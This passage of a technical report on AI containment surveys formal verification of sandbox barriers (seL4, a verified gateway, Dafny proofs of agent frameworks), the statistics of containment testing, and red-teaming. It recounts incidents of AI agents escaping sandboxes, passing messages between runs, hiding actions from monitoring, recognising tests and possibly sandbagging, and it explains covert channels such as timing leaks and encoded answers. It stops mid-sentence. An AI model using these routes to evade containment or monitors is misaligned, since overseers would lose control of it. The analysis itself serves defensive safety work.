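A laboratory can claim a one-in-a-million chance that all its layers will fail only if its alarms work independently of the barriers and each reset is complete. In July, agents left messages that other agents could use, so ending one agent's run would not have erased what it had learned. After an alarm, the laboratory would have to stop every copy of the model, wipe all shared storage and repair the weakness before restarting.

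Designers can also make it harder for a model to find what the outer defences share, by preventing it from reading the network's settings or seeing which defences lie beyond the sandbox. But secrecy is a poor main defence, because the model may have read about the equipment. It is safer to assume, in the spirit of the Walske criteria, that the model already controls the sandbox, and then work out how well the remaining layers would hold.

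The model's skill can be a common cause of failure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the next model will be good enough at finding software flaws to defeat any software barrier the laboratory owns. Then the chance that three software barriers fail together is at least 1%, even if different companies wrote them and different teams run them. Varied software helps when the model knows one product's flaws better than another's, but it does little against a model that is better at finding flaws than everyone who built the barriers.

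This strengthens the case for making physical disconnection one of the layers. OpenAI has partly done this, but its offline network keeps some outside connections because staff need them to operate and monitor experiments, according to Diario TI. A sufficiently skilled model would focus on those connections, so the equipment that guards them has to be simple enough for someone to check completely.

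## Proving that a barrier meets its specification

OpenAI's offline training network still has a few outside connections, and testing cannot completely check the equipment that guards them. Even a device that reads a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 585 years to test them all. Formal verification instead uses a machine-checked mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification for every input.

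### How a refinement proof works

Suppose a laboratory sends all results out of its evaluation network through one gateway, which may release no more than 10 MB a day. Engineers begin with an abstract specification, which describes the permitted behaviour but not how a program achieves it. This specification tracks one number, *T*, the bytes released so far that day. The gateway may release a file of *n* bytes only if *T* + *n* ≤ 10,000,000. Otherwise it refuses the file. Releasing the file increases *T* by *n*, and *T* returns to zero at midnight.

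The engineers also need a concrete model, which describes the actual program and how it uses memory. They define a relation *R* that pairs each state of the program with the abstract state it represents. For the gateway, *R* pairs a state in which the program's counter is 5,000 with the abstract state in which *T* = 5,000.

They then prove that *R* pairs the two starting states. They also prove that if *R* pairs the abstract state σ with the program state *s*, and the program can move from *s* to *s*′, then the specification permits a move that releases the same data and goes from σ to some σ′ that *R* pairs with *s*′. Every run of the program therefore matches a permitted run of the specification. Computer scientists call this a refinement proof, and the step-by-step method forward simulation.

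Suppose the program keeps its counter in 32 bits. The counter can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295, and larger sums wrap round to start again from zero. If the gateway has released 10 bytes and the model tries to send another 4,294,967,290, the program calculates a total of 4, which is under the limit, and releases more than 4 GB. Testing with files of ordinary sizes will probably never reveal the error, but nobody can complete the proof while it remains, because the specification permits no step that matches this release.

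A proof can also rule out attacks that nobody has thought of. If a malformed file could make the gateway run an attacker's code, the attacker could make it release 11 MB, which the specification forbids. If the proof is correct and the model of the program is accurate, no such file exists, even though the specification doesn't mention malformed files. This is the main advantage of proof when a barrier has to contain an AI model that may be better at finding flaws than the people who built the barrier.

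### What a proof leaves open

In the workshop slides *Verification / Security / Containment*, Kumar (2019) distinguished what people want, the formal specification, the formal model of the implementation, and what the real system does. A proof connects only the specification and the model. Kumar used the term "specification gap" for a mismatch between what people want and the specification, and "modelling gap" for a mismatch between the model and the real system.

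The gateway has a specification gap. Because *T* returns to zero at midnight, an AI model could send 10 MB at 11:59 p.m. and another 10 MB two minutes later. The program would still meet its specification, but the laboratory wanted no more than 10 MB to leave in any 24 hours.

It would have a modelling gap if a technician ran a second cable out of the room, or if the gateway took the time from a server that the AI model could alter. Someone has to compare the specification with the original requirement to find the midnight problem, and inspect the room to find the cable.

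### seL4, a kernel with a proof

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can defeat every protection built on top of it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification describes. Among earlier attempts, a UCLA project in the 1970s finished only 20% of its proofs in five person-years, and the simplifications it needed made the kernel about ten times slower.

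seL4 has only 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, in keeping with Anderson's condition that a reference monitor be small enough to prove. Its designers kept only basic functions such as managing memory and passing messages, and left device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs.

The team wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel does, and a more detailed one that adds the data structures and algorithms. They proved that the detailed specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the detailed one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. They modelled the programs running on the kernel as able to change anything within their reach in any way. The result therefore covers harmless, faulty and malicious programs without anyone having to predict what a program will do.

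The seL4 kernel's proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into general methods and tools. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team could build and verify a similar kernel in about eight person-years, roughly twice the effort of ordinary development. The proof is 200,000 lines long, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel.

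Students who had used the kernel in several projects and developers who were adapting it to a new processor had already found 16 defects in its code. Verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but Klein and colleagues report that even simple ones could often crash the kernel or open a security hole. These figures don't include the design errors that the team had fixed while proving that the detailed specification refined the abstract one.

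Changing verified software can take a lot of work. When the team added a request that combined several existing ones, updating the proof took less than a week. Another change, which made message passing more efficient, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again, because it broke facts that many other parts of the proof relied on. An AI laboratory constantly rewrites its research code, so it should verify only a small barrier that it rarely needs to change.

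### What the seL4 proof assumes

The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. For some processors, the team has since removed the assumption about the compiler by checking its output. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. One that matters a great deal for AI is that no device other than the processor and its memory-management hardware may access memory directly, unless someone also verifies the software that controls the device.

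Graphics processors, which run most large AI models, normally access memory directly, so a laboratory could not simply install seL4 on its AI servers and rely on its proof. It would be easier to run the verified software on a small gateway computer between those servers and everything else, and to assume the servers could send the gateway anything.

Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that nobody has fully proved that seL4's abstract specification matches the descriptions in its reference manual. A developer who builds a barrier by following the manual is therefore still relying partly on unproved statements, 17 years after the original result. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs establish exactly what people have stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want."

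### The helicopter trial

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried the approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* recounts that in 2013 a red team of professional penetration testers broke into the original version so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

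Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and sends commands to a separate computer that flies the aircraft. Fisher describes in *Formal Methods at Scale* how they ran seL4 on the mission computer with two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for the camera software on ordinary Linux.

DARPA's red team received all the code and documentation and full administrator control of the camera partition. In effect, they started from a successful break-in, but they failed to reach the rest of the computer. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

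An AI evaluation could use the same arrangement, with the model in place of the camera software. It would then not matter much whether the model took over its own partition, because the design would already assume that it had. But an AI model would be somewhat harder to contain. The camera software had a narrow job, and the mission computer could check the data it sent. A model under evaluation produces much more varied output, and researchers want to read it.

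The HACMS engineers also had to get the settings right. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and permissions, and one wrong permission could open a path through even a perfect kernel. Their software generated the settings from a diagram of the components, along with a proof that the settings allowed only the connections in the diagram. Configuration errors also caused Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's failure of September 20. If a laboratory generated its network settings this way, a stray route to the internet would make the proof fail.

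Some steps in the HACMS argument were still informal. Engineers had proved that a precise model of the program that applies the settings at start-up was correct, but had not proved this of its code. They also relied on ordinary reasoning to conclude from the diagram that the whole aircraft was secure. A red team's failure to break in doesn't prove these steps, though it makes a serious mistake in them less likely.

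### Timing channels outside the proof

After the original proof, researchers proved that, in a suitably configured seL4 system, no component can learn about another without permission. That result covers storage channels, in which one program leaves information somewhere that another can read, but it doesn't cover timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the seL4 proof doesn't model time, so it can't support any claim about how long things take.

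Programs that take turns on a processor share its caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. One program can fill a cache or leave it alone, and the next program can tell which it did by timing its own memory accesses. Lampson described much the same trick with disks in 1973, but a processor has many more shared parts and switches between programs far more often.

*Time Protection* (2018) proposed that operating systems should isolate programs in time as well as in memory. The kernel would divide each shared hardware component between programs where possible. Otherwise, it would clear the component before switching programs, then wait until a fixed time so that programs could learn nothing from how long the switch took.

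A kernel cannot clear a part of the processor if the manufacturer provides no way to do so. Heiser (2018), one of seL4's designers, reported that every processor his group evaluated had a timing channel that software could not close. On one Intel processor, the best available countermeasures cut the capacity of a cache channel by about 95% but did not reduce another channel, which ran through the hardware that predicts where a program will jump next.

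Researchers can now describe these requirements mathematically. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) linked time protection to the existing seL4 proofs, and Sison reports that an open-source processor has since gained the missing features. The full proof is still in progress. Until it is finished, a laboratory can avoid most of the problem by using extra hardware, so that a contained model never shares a processor with software that has an outside connection.

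### A box that answers one question

Kumar applied formal verification directly to AI containment. He built a box for an "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. An answer can still do harm by exploiting a flaw in the computer that displays it or by manipulating the person who reads it. His box therefore used Stuart Armstrong's proposal to reward the AI only when nobody sees its answer.

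Kumar's example task was to factorize a product of two primes, such as 15. The AI submits a pair of numbers. With equal probability, the box either prints the pair and gives no reward, or erases the pair and gives a reward of 1 if the two numbers multiply to the original number. An AI whose only goal is the reward then has no reason to influence the reader.

The specification takes fewer than ten lines. Kumar used CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, to implement it in machine code for ordinary x86 processors, and the proof covers the machine code itself. He still had to trust that the computer loaded the code correctly and that his mathematical model of the processor was accurate. His slides also describe a separate demonstration in which a verified compiler runs on a verified processor design. That demonstration still required trust in the formal requirements, the external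 memory and the tools that turn a circuit description into a working chip.

This chain of proof is impressive, but the few lines of specification at the top have gaps. The printed specification doesn't require the factors to be prime, so an AI could answer "1 and 15" and collect the full reward. The box also doesn't check the multiplication before it prints an answer, so an AI that didn't care about the reward could send a long message through the verified machine code by encoding it in two enormous numbers.

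If the box printed only correct answers, the AI would have four choices for 15: 3 and 5, 5 and 3, 1 and 15, or 15 and 1, so it could leak two bits per question. If the box also rejected 1 and always printed the smaller number first, only one answer would remain and the choice of numbers would leak nothing. Kumar presented the task as a toy, but the example shows how much can go wrong in a specification of fewer than ten lines, and one for a real evaluation would be far longer.

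### Treating the AI as any possible output

Moon and Varshney also use refinement in their proof about an agent framework, the software between a model and the outside world. They write the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They represent the AI as a procedure with no body that may return any value of type Action, so the proof must hold for every such value.

Their safety policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′). It covers the state *s* before a step, the action *a* that the AI requests, the event *e* that the framework lets out and the state *s*′ afterwards. If the framework refuses an action, *e* is an event with no effect. The theorem needs two results:

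- In the abstract model, every step satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
- The framework refines the abstract model, and whenever an abstract step satisfies its policy, the matching step of the framework satisfies the framework's version.

For any run of the framework, refinement guarantees a matching run of the abstract model on the same actions. Every step of the abstract run is safe, so every step of the original run is safe too. To extend this result to a deployed system, Moon and Varshney also assume that every external effect appears in the model as an event.

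They tried this on PocketFlow, a very small framework that offers the AI four kinds of action. Their policy lets an agent read files only inside its assigned workspace, use only tools on an approved list and take a limited number of steps.

Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to help answer questions. They compared runs in which the model that wrote the safety property had access to the framework's code with runs in which it did not. They worried that a model with access would define safety as whatever the code already did.

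Dafny accepted every final proof, and each path through the program took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check. PocketFlow's control loop is far smaller than a kernel, so comparing this result with the 20 person-years spent on seL4 would be misleading. The result suggests that proofs for small, simple barriers may soon take little effort, and an untrustworthy AI can write them as long as the proof checker is trustworthy.

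### The specification that passed every check

Moon and Varshney put each AI-written specification through three quality gates before the final proof. The first checked that Dafny could read it. The other two required Dafny to reject a version with the proof emptied out and a version with a deliberate mistake.

One specification passed all three gates even though part of it was vacuous, that is, true only because it applied to nothing. For example, a rule might require every file in the deletion log to be on an approved list. If nothing in the model writes to the log, the log stays empty and the rule holds no matter what the agent deletes.

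Similarly, the standard template for safety properties had no field that matched the document-retrieval agent's main effect. A model that could see the code left the nearest field blank because it didn't match, so the property about that field was automatically true. Another model, without access to the code, used the field as a stand-in for that effect, so there was something to check.

Moon and Varshney report this failure and propose another gate, which would check that each safety property covers at least one thing that can happen. That would catch empty rules, but not a rule that covers the wrong thing, such as the midnight reset in the gateway example. Someone who understands the requirement still has to read the specification, and a laboratory should be very reluctant to leave that job to a model related to the one it wants to contain.

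### When every effect must pass through the interface

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every external effect passes through the verified interface. That assumption fails if the agent can call other software directly, reach the network by another route or exploit a bug in the operating system. Moon and Varshney recommend ordinary sandboxes to guard against this.

Many popular agent frameworks are far from satisfying the assumption. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four widely used systems, including OpenClaw, which can install new tools and modify its own code. In all four, the software that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the software that handled untrusted input, so an attacker who took over the input handling could bypass the file check. These systems are for personal use, and a frontier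 laboratory's evaluation software may well separate these components better.

A harder problem is that some evaluations need a very broad action. A proof about an interface that offers "read this file" and "search this list" rules out a great deal, but if the interface offers "run this program", almost anything can happen inside that one permitted action. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee then covers only what someone can establish about the programs. Cybersecurity evaluations are among the most dangerous tests that laboratories conduct, and they nearly always require the model to write and run programs. For these, the proof has to be about a lower boundary, such as the kernel or the gateway.

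Permitted actions can also have effects that the proof doesn't describe. A correct proof that OpenAI's models used only approved services would not have prevented the July attack, because the package store was an approved service.

### A narrower use of automated reasoning

A developer who can't verify a whole program can still check it for particular mistakes. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) presents COBALT, a tool that looks for arithmetic errors such as the overflow in the gateway's counter. COBALT translates suspicious code into a formula and passes the formula to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying it. Z3 either finds values that trigger the error or proves that none exist within stated limits.

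Blain used it to find suspect code in four open-source projects, and the developers of one, the encryption library wolfSSL, confirmed the problem and fixed it. But the formulas describe small extracts, so a check elsewhere in the program might already prevent a reported error. If the tool finds no error, that result covers only the arithmetic in the extract. Blain also argues that such a tool might have helped before a test in April 2026, when Anthropic told its Claude Mythos model to try to escape a sandbox and the model succeeded. This is speculation, as Blain largely concedes, because Anthropic hasn't published the flaw involved.

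### The running example as a formal predicate

The rule that a model under evaluation must not affect any system outside its test environment can also become a mathematical statement. Read literally, it means that nothing the model does makes any difference outside. For any two sequences of model outputs *a* and *b*, every outside machine *m* and every time *t*,

state(*m*, *t*, *a*) = state(*m*, *t*, *b*).

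Computer scientists call this kind of condition noninterference. It is clear, but like the literal rule it forbids the evaluation, because a researcher's laptop is an outside machine and has to display the model's answers.

A more useful version restricts what leaves the evaluation network. Let *P* be the approved list of outside machines and *w*(*s*) the number of bytes released in the 24 hours before state *s*. Define Safe(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) to be true if event *e* sends nothing out, or if

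destination(*e*) ∈ *P* and *w*(*s*) + size(*e*) ≤ 10,000,000.

Using the previous 24 hours instead of the calendar day removes the midnight problem. The illustrative requirement earlier in this report also assumed that an attacker might control any one internal service. If *C* is the set of those services, the full statement is:

for every service *c* in *C*, every sequence of model outputs and every possible behaviour of *c*, Safe(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds at every step *i*.

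The statement must hold for every possible behaviour of *c*. If OpenAI had tried to prove it before July, it would have had to treat the package store as able to do anything its connections allowed. The proof would have failed, and the failure would have shown that the store was the cause. If OpenAI had instead described the store as a service that only delivers packages, the proof could have succeeded and given false comfort.

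This predicate covers the requirements about outside connections and the volume of data. It can't express the requirement that no password found inside the boundary works outside it, because that depends on other people's computers.

A proof shows that the chance of a violation is zero in the mathematical model, but in the real laboratory that chance can be as high as the chance that one of the proof's assumptions is false. For example, a processor might be faulty, or a technician might have added a cable. The proof leaves less to estimate, but someone still has to estimate the chance of such failures to arrive at a probability like the one-in-a-million figure from the previous section.

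### Could proof cover more than the barrier?

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of proof, called guaranteed safe AI. Developers would write a mathematical model of the world in which an AI acts and a specification of acceptable outcomes. A verifier would then check a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, before anyone relied on the AI. Dalrymple also launched the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop the necessary tools.

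One objection is that such proofs take too much skilled labour. Moon and Varshney's work weakens this objection, at least for small systems, since AI models can now write some of the proofs.

Critics argue more convincingly that nobody can write an adequate model of the world. To prove that an AI running a power grid will never cause a blackout, engineers would need equations for the weather, ageing cables and millions of customers. Even the seL4 team, working with one small program, accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people must check them by other means.

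Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. It can allow for a wide range of possibilities, just as the seL4 proof covers anything a program might do with the access it has. This is a fair reply, but the more possibilities the model includes, the fewer of the AI's actions anyone can prove safe. For example, if the model allows for any weather at all, no plan for running the grid can be proved safe.

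This problem is much smaller for containment because the laboratory builds the environment itself. To prove that a gateway releases no more than 10 MB a day, the laboratory needs an accurate description of the gateway and its connections, not equations for the weather. It can also simplify both until the description is manageable. Someone who doubts that guaranteed safe AI will work for power grids can therefore still think that laboratories should verify their gateways.

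People are difficult to model even in a simple environment, and no equation predicts whether a paragraph will persuade a researcher to copy a file to the wrong place. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude deception and manipulation from their guarantee. A laboratory can reduce the danger by restricting what the model may send to people. For example, a message containing only two prime factors is about as safe as a message can be. But most evaluations need much more detailed answers, and no proof about the gateway will show that those answers are harmless to read.

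### The computability argument

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that containing a superintelligent AI is impossible in principle. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a given program would harm people. Take any harmless program *X* and write a new one that runs *X* and, if *X* finishes, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when *X* finishes, so the procedure could determine whether any such *X* finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve it for every program.

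The mathematics is sound, but it applies to a container that works by predicting what the AI will do, and a barrier doesn't have to do that. The seL4 kernel already keeps programs out of each other's memory, even when nobody can tell whether those programs will ever finish. The gateway likewise checks a destination against a list and a number against a limit, without having to predict what the model will do, and both checks always finish.

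The barrier is overcautious, so it doesn't need to tell harmful from harmless. It will block 11 MB of holiday photographs as firmly as 11 MB of stolen data. Alfonseca and colleagues' argument rules out a test that stops every harmful program and permits every harmless one, but not a barrier that also stops many harmless things.

Their argument becomes relevant again once something useful has passed through the barrier. Suppose the model writes a short program, the gateway correctly releases it, and a researcher wants to run it on an ordinary computer. No general procedure can determine whether the program is safe. The researcher could try to prove that this particular program is harmless, which may be possible if it is simple, or run it behind a barrier of its own.

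## What testing can establish

A proof about a gateway relies on assumptions about the room around it, so a laboratory also has to test the equipment it has installed. Testing can reveal a stray cable or a wrong setting. It can also help estimate how often a barrier fails, but it cannot establish very low failure rates.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a barrier fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it survives *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* clean trials, a tester can rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%, so the largest value the tester can't rule out satisfies

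(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure probability. The table applies it to a laboratory that performs 100,000 runs a year.

| Claimed limit on failures per run | Clean runs needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About a day |
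| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 11 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 30 years |

The evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks. If a model had attempted each task once without crossing the boundary, the laboratory could have claimed at most that the failure rate was below about 1 in 300, even if the real rate was far lower.

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. In practice, a laboratory would repair the barrier after a failure, so the earlier trials would describe a barrier that no longer exists. Strictly speaking, the trial count has to restart from zero.

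### A billion flight hours

Aircraft engineers face a much harder version of this problem. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, regulators require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operating life of all aircraft of a given type. A modern type makes perhaps 100 million to a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. The maximum acceptable rate is therefore roughly one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

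To support that figure by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still take 340 years. Bloomfield and Rushby give a shorter time, 115,000 years (about a billion hours), because they set a lower standard. After a billion hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another billion without one is only about even.

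Two papers made this case in 1993. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* showed that standard statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing. It also concluded that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix faults, don't remove this requirement. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice. Combining several kinds of evidence helped, but not enough to justify the failure rates designers claimed for complex software.

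Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. This calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, which testing can't establish at such low rates.

The same objection applies to an AI laboratory's layers. After 300 trials of each of three barriers without a failure, the laboratory could claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 for each, and multiply these to get one in a million. But none of those 900 trials would show whether a single cause could defeat all three barriers. Showing directly that all three fail together no more than once in a million demands would again take about 3 million trials.

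### How aircraft certification responds

Since testing can't demonstrate the target, regulators also look at how a manufacturer designed and built the software. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into levels A to E by the worst consequence of a failure, with level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The level determines how much evidence the manufacturer must produce and how much of that evidence someone other than the developers must check.

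At level A, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code. They must also show that the tests exercise the code thoroughly. For a decision with several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a gateway releases a file only if the destination is approved and the daily total is within its limit. Three tests are enough: one where both conditions hold, one where only the destination check fails, and one where only the limit check fails.

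Such tests would not reveal that the daily total should never have been reset at midnight, because the code meets its requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby outline a newer proposal for US aircraft certification that separates the checks more clearly. Under it, developers must show that the specification captures the requirements, that the software meets the specification, and that anything in the software beyond the requirements does no unacceptable harm. The last check would have been useful for OpenAI's package store.

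### From good process to a failure rate

One objection is that none of this yields a failure rate. A manufacturer can meet every objective in DO-178C and still not know whether its software will fail once in a million hours or once in a billion. The standard warns against treating a software level as a failure rate in safety calculations.

Bloomfield and Rushby think design evidence can justify confidence that the software has no faults, and that engineers can combine this confidence with a feasible amount of testing. If they are 95% confident that the software has no faults and it then runs for *n* hours without failure, they can expect about 10*n* more hours without failure. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing could be enough to begin service. Each year without failure then supports a claim about the following year.

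The strength of this argument depends heavily on the initial 95%. Let *c* be the confidence that the system has no faults, and let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would survive the first *n* hours anyway. If faults cause failures at a constant rate, the chance that the system survives another 10*n* hours is

[*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*^11] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*].

Nobody knows *x*, so the cautious choice is the value that gives the smallest result. The chance is then at least 96% when *c* is 95%, and at least 60% when *c* is 50%. Testing therefore adds about one percentage point in the first case and ten in the second, and nearly all the rest comes from the engineers' judgement of the design.

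In aviation, that judgement rests on a long record. Manufacturers and airlines report incidents, investigators look for the causes, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as the US regulator did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. AI containment has little such history, and that history includes failures. According to Diario TI, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations since July about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. An engineer would struggle to justify 95% confidence in a new sandbox from that record.

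### Why clean trials mean less for AI

Bloomfield and Rushby list conditions that statistical testing must meet even to support modest claims. Testers must draw the trials at random from the situations the system will face in use, and the test environment must match the real one. Testers also need a reliable way to tell success from failure, and the future must resemble the past. All of these conditions are hard to meet in AI evaluations.

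A containment failure can go unnoticed for weeks. OpenAI's models first reached the internet 54 days before the alert that exposed the July incident. A laboratory that counted every run without an alert as successfully contained would have included some of the failures in its evidence of safety.

The trials may also leave out the situations that matter. A thousand one-hour runs without a failure, for example, would provide little evidence about the third day of a single run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and then restored limited access.

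A test series can contain far fewer independent trials than runs. Suppose a laboratory performs 3,000 clean runs over 30 weeks, and staff rebuild the network settings once a week. For random failures during a run, the laboratory has up to 3,000 trials and a limit of 1 in 1,000. All the runs in a week share the same settings, so for mistakes in the settings it has only 30 trials and a limit of about 1 in 10. The configuration errors of 2026 suggest that the limit for settings mistakes is arguably the more relevant one.

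Runs can affect one another too. In July, agents left messages that later agents could use, so the chance of a breach probably rose as the evaluation went on. The average breach rate over the early runs would have understated the risk in later ones.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would otherwise. If it recognizes a fraction *r* of the trials and never misbehaves in those, only (1 − *r*)*n* trials provide evidence about its ordinary conduct, and the limit becomes

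3 / [(1 − *r*)*n*].

With 3,000 clean runs and *r* at 90%, the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the model recognizes every test, the clean runs provide no evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

OpenAI's September guidelines address this problem by advising developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set thresholds at which the work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also advise hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring of that reasoning. This matters for testing because the reasoning is one of the few places where a developer might see that a model has recognized a test. But a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, so any measured value of *r* may be too low.

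### How quickly a result ages

Even a perfect test describes only the model tested, and developers replace their models every few months. METR measures a model's capability by how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Other estimates of the doubling time later that year were closer to four months.

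If the length of task doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) after *t* months. It increases by about 19% during a 30-day test. A year after the test it is eight times as long, and after two years 64 times. It would double 90 times in the 30 years the laboratory needs to complete 3 million runs, so the earliest results would be worthless long before the last run.

Task length is only a rough guide to a model's ability to get past a barrier, so nobody can calculate the new failure rate from METR's curve. The curve does suggest, though, that a test result should expire when a stronger model arrives, even if the certificate is recent.

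According to Diario TI, OpenAI will make attacks on its own infrastructure part of the evaluations that determine whether a new training run may continue.

### What red-teaming establishes

Red-teaming tests a safeguard by having people or models try to defeat it. Ordinary runs sample what the tested model happens to do, but red-teamers look for the worst it could do, so one capable attacker may find in a day a flaw that a million ordinary runs would miss. But the attempts are not random trials, so they can't be put into the formula to obtain a failure rate.

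A failed attack shows only that attackers with a given level of skill, access and time did not find a way through. The more they had of each, the stronger the evidence that the system is secure. The red team that failed to break out of the helicopter's camera partition had all the code and full control of the partition, so its failure was fairly strong evidence. The same failure by a team with only a login and a few hours would have shown very little.

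OpenAI now uses its own models as attackers. In August it announced that it was investing in automation to continuously test its network boundaries against simulated attacks. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend attacking sandboxes with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, once a safety analysis has cleared their use. This is a good idea because a checkpoint's ability is close to that of the model the sandbox has to contain. The guidelines also recommend testing every service that a model could access during training.

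The OpenAI account of October 23 describes a large campaign of this kind, and Diario TI adds some detail. Teams of agents, built on the OpenAI models with the strongest cybersecurity skills, attacked isolated copies of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI gave them code and configuration details, and set goals such as reaching an outside server, crossing an internal security boundary or passing information between environments that should have been separate. Diario TI, citing the website Interesting Engineering, reports that the campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

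The agents found previously unknown flaws and configuration errors, and some agents escaped. In one experiment, models in separate virtual machines exchanged secrets created for the test, although the machines had no network connection.

The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. That is encouraging, but it may mean either that few flaws remained or that these agents couldn't find the rest. Suppose a team finds 40 flaws in the first week, then 20, 10 and 5, with the same effort each week. If the halving continues, the team will find about 5 more. A stronger model could still find another 40 in its first week, and OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws that are unknown today.

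METR and Redwood Research provided an independent check on OpenAI's findings. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

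An AI model used to test the barrier around another model might also deliberately hold back, and the result would look the same as if the barrier were strong. A laboratory can partly check for this by planting flaws of its own. If the attackers find all 20 planted flaws, the laboratory can be 95% confident that they would find at least 86% of flaws of that type. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones and the attackers can't tell which flaws were planted.

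### What a test report should contain

A statement like "our strongest models attacked the sandbox" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the result. The table lists five things a useful report would contain and compares them with what OpenAI published about its campaign.

| Item | What the report should state | OpenAI's campaign, according to Diario TI |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Hours of work, computing used and number of separate attempts | Hundreds of billions of tokens |
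| Access | Documents, code, accounts and starting position | Code and configuration details, on isolated copies |
| Capability of the attacker | Scores on the same tests as the model to be contained, and how many planted flaws the attacker found | OpenAI's models with the strongest cybersecurity skills |
| Coverage | Which services and routes the attackers tried, and which they did not | Several types of goal |
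| Faults over time | Number and severity found per unit of effort, with the date of each repair | Fewer as the campaign went on |

The first two entries in the last column are reasonably informative. The last entry would be much more useful with numbers, since "fewer" could mean a fall from 40 flaws a week to 20 or to none.

To judge how much such a report supports, Singh and colleagues list fifteen dimensions of evidence, including containment, the realism of the network, the quality of the logs and the credibility of the simulated attacks. A reviewer grades each one as strong, moderate, weak, absent or unclear. To earn a strong grade for containment, a developer needs a tested boundary and a tested way to intervene. For attacks, the developer has to document who the attacker is, how they get in, what they target and what happens if they succeed.

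These grades turn the paper's weakest-evidence rule into a formula. If Rel(*D*) is the set of dimensions that claim *D* can't do without, and *e*(*d*) is the grade for dimension *d*, the limit on the claim is

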